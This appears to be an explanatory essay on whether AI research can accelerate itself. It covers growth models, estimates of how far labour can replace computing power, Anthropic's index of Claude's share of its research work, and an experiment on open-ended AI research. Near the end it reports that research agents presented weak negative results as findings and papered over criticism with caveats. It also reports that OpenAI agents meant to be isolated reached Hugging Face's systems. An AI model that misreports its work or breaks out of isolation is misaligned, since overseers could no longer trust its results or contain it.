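A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. F is the research effort the company gets from its research computing power, K, and its research labour, L. The exponent φ measures whether progress becomes easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, L includes all the AI researchers the chips can run, so L grows with A.

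Suppose for now that effort grows in step with labour. The loop then accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1. If the sum is 1.1, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. If the sum is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

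### How far labour can replace computing power

The objection is that researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for it. How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ%.

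With equal weight on both inputs, the standard formula for research effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table keeps computing power fixed at 1 and increases only the labour.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0.83 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | Unlimited |

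If σ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers achieve only twice as much. If σ is 2, they achieve 266 times as much. When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on what adding researchers can achieve, so a software-only explosion would need φ to be greater than 1. In that case human researchers alone could have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. For the second, they assumed that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that such an experiment became more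 expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The second estimate was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is doubtful too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final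 training runs. That puts the ratio of research to training at nine to one instead of one to three, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

Tom Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates for other industries imply that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI progress by a factor of between 2 and about 100. Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible, because such researchers could choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to save. The estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, and they cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them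 smarter.

Davidson adds that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. A sceptic could reply that only these experiments count, but Davidson argues that progress in algorithms would have slowed if they were a real bottleneck.

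The last argument has a gap, because training runs were growing four- or fivefold a year during that time. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power for training. With T at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the training runs grow. If real algorithms are even partly like this, past progress in software depended on more chips and does not show what would happen without them.

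Davidson's claim about the ceiling depends on imagining what superintelligent researchers would do, so it is about as uncertain as Yudkowsky's and Kelly's claims about how much a faster mind could learn without new data. His tentative best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1. Computing power would then hardly matter at first but could limit progress later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Davidson and Houlden consider a milder outcome in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, giving about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

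*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models separately how better technology lets each chip do more research and how it shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. In the model, the tasks complement each other, so more efficient AI is a poor substitute for AI that can take over the remaining human tasks. The model leaves this dispute open because it does not cover the conditions under which a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would prevent an explosion.

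### Claude's share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

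Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none reached AL5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

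Anthropic built the index from its own records, including Slack messages. The index measures shares of the work, not speed. If the work Claude now leads used to take 26% of the time and now took none, and everything else continued at its old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The work at AL3 has presumably become faster too, but the index does not measure by how much.

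Other figures from Anthropic are also hard to convert into speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code needs more checking, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison doesn't show how much time better decisions would save.

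METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the size and wording of the report's staff survey, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automates all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as depending almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

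### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI's contribution is large enough to keep progress accelerating if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They multiply three quantities, each of which gives the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

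Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency. This is a more detailed version of Yudkowsky's k, the amount of further improvement that each improvement brings.

They set the first quantity at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of efficiency has come with a doubling of effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which would then double efficiency again. Each point must therefore increase research effort by about 15%.

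Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Staff at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out at 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency brings only about 47% more effort instead of 100%, so the acceleration would not sustain itself.

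Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation, and changing one input can reverse the result. They took the threefold growth in efficiency from a 2024 study, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth that covers more of the training process. Using that estimate instead lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, and the loop would already sustain itself. However, they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, or at most about 4% per point over the same 16 points, which is below either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so even a correct figure for the past two years would not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

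An acceleration could also stop early. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast. The acceleration could also be narrow, because AI might improve much faster at designing algorithms, a task whose results computers can often check, than at the rest of the economy's work. Forethought is more optimistic that narrow progress would spread. It argues that an AI inside a data centre could design an algorithm that learns from few examples, and that this algorithm would very likely work on real-world tasks too. Those tasks would then still require outside data, but much less of it. Cunningham and colleagues accept that such spillovers are possible.

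Over a longer period, the company's dealings with the wider economy create further feedback loops. A better model brings in more income, which the company spends on chips and data that make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their estimate, partly because the loops are slower.

### Two rejected papers

A company can fully automate the tasks that computers can score and still depend on people to decide what is worth studying. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that is harder for computers to score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers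 who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own. They then dismissed these ideas after testing them on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, left more than half of the budget for model use unspent, and wrote papers that exceeded the conference's length limit.

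The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. In this case, a reasonably good check did not lead to improvement because the agents did not know how to act on it.

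Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a single model or scaffold does not explain them. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers. The result could change quickly, as scores on coding benchmarks have.

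Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects similar weaknesses to persist. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he writes that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each model brings bigger improvements than the last and nothing is lost to friction. He expects friction to undermine these conditions, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

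Lambert's first source of friction is that agents are good at optimising one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lowering a model's error on a test does not always make the model more useful. The second is that each extra agent adds less. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents and perhaps something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day for agents to do. Similar models also tend to try similar solutions. The third, which Lambert considers a smaller obstacle, is that people have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

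Kirgis's experiment supports the first point. The second is less certain, because agents can also give tasks to other agents, and Lambert gives no measurements to support his view that they will soon run out of useful tasks. His reasons also don't fully support his conclusion, because even though friction lowers the gain from each cycle, growth can still be exponential or faster if enough of the gain remains. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether enough remains, but the available data do not settle the question.

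### Predictions and untested cases

Several earlier writers anticipated parts of this. Hanson doubted that a firm like UberTool could pull ahead without relying on others, and AI companies do depend heavily on chips and data from elsewhere. Chollet expected that improving one part of a system would expose a bottleneck in another, as happened when Claude wrote more code than people could review. Schaul's emphasis on feedback is consistent with agents doing best where a computer can score the result. In tests that Cunningham and colleagues cite, models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging. Schaul's conditions are less helpful in explaining why an agent that receives sound criticism only adds caveats.

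No company has a model that builds its successor alone, so the arguments about what happens once people no longer take part in the research remain untested. These include whether Good's machine would set off an intelligence explosion, and whether the speed of factories would limit a society of fast minds like Hutter's. Long chains of successors are also untested. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how an agent could trust every later version of itself, and Tětek and colleagues calculated how badly small errors could compound. People in today's laboratories still supervise the work between one model and the next, so a run of successful models is little evidence about either problem.

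Researchers experimenting on an isolated system would have to check that it is actually isolated, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* also mentions this intrusion.
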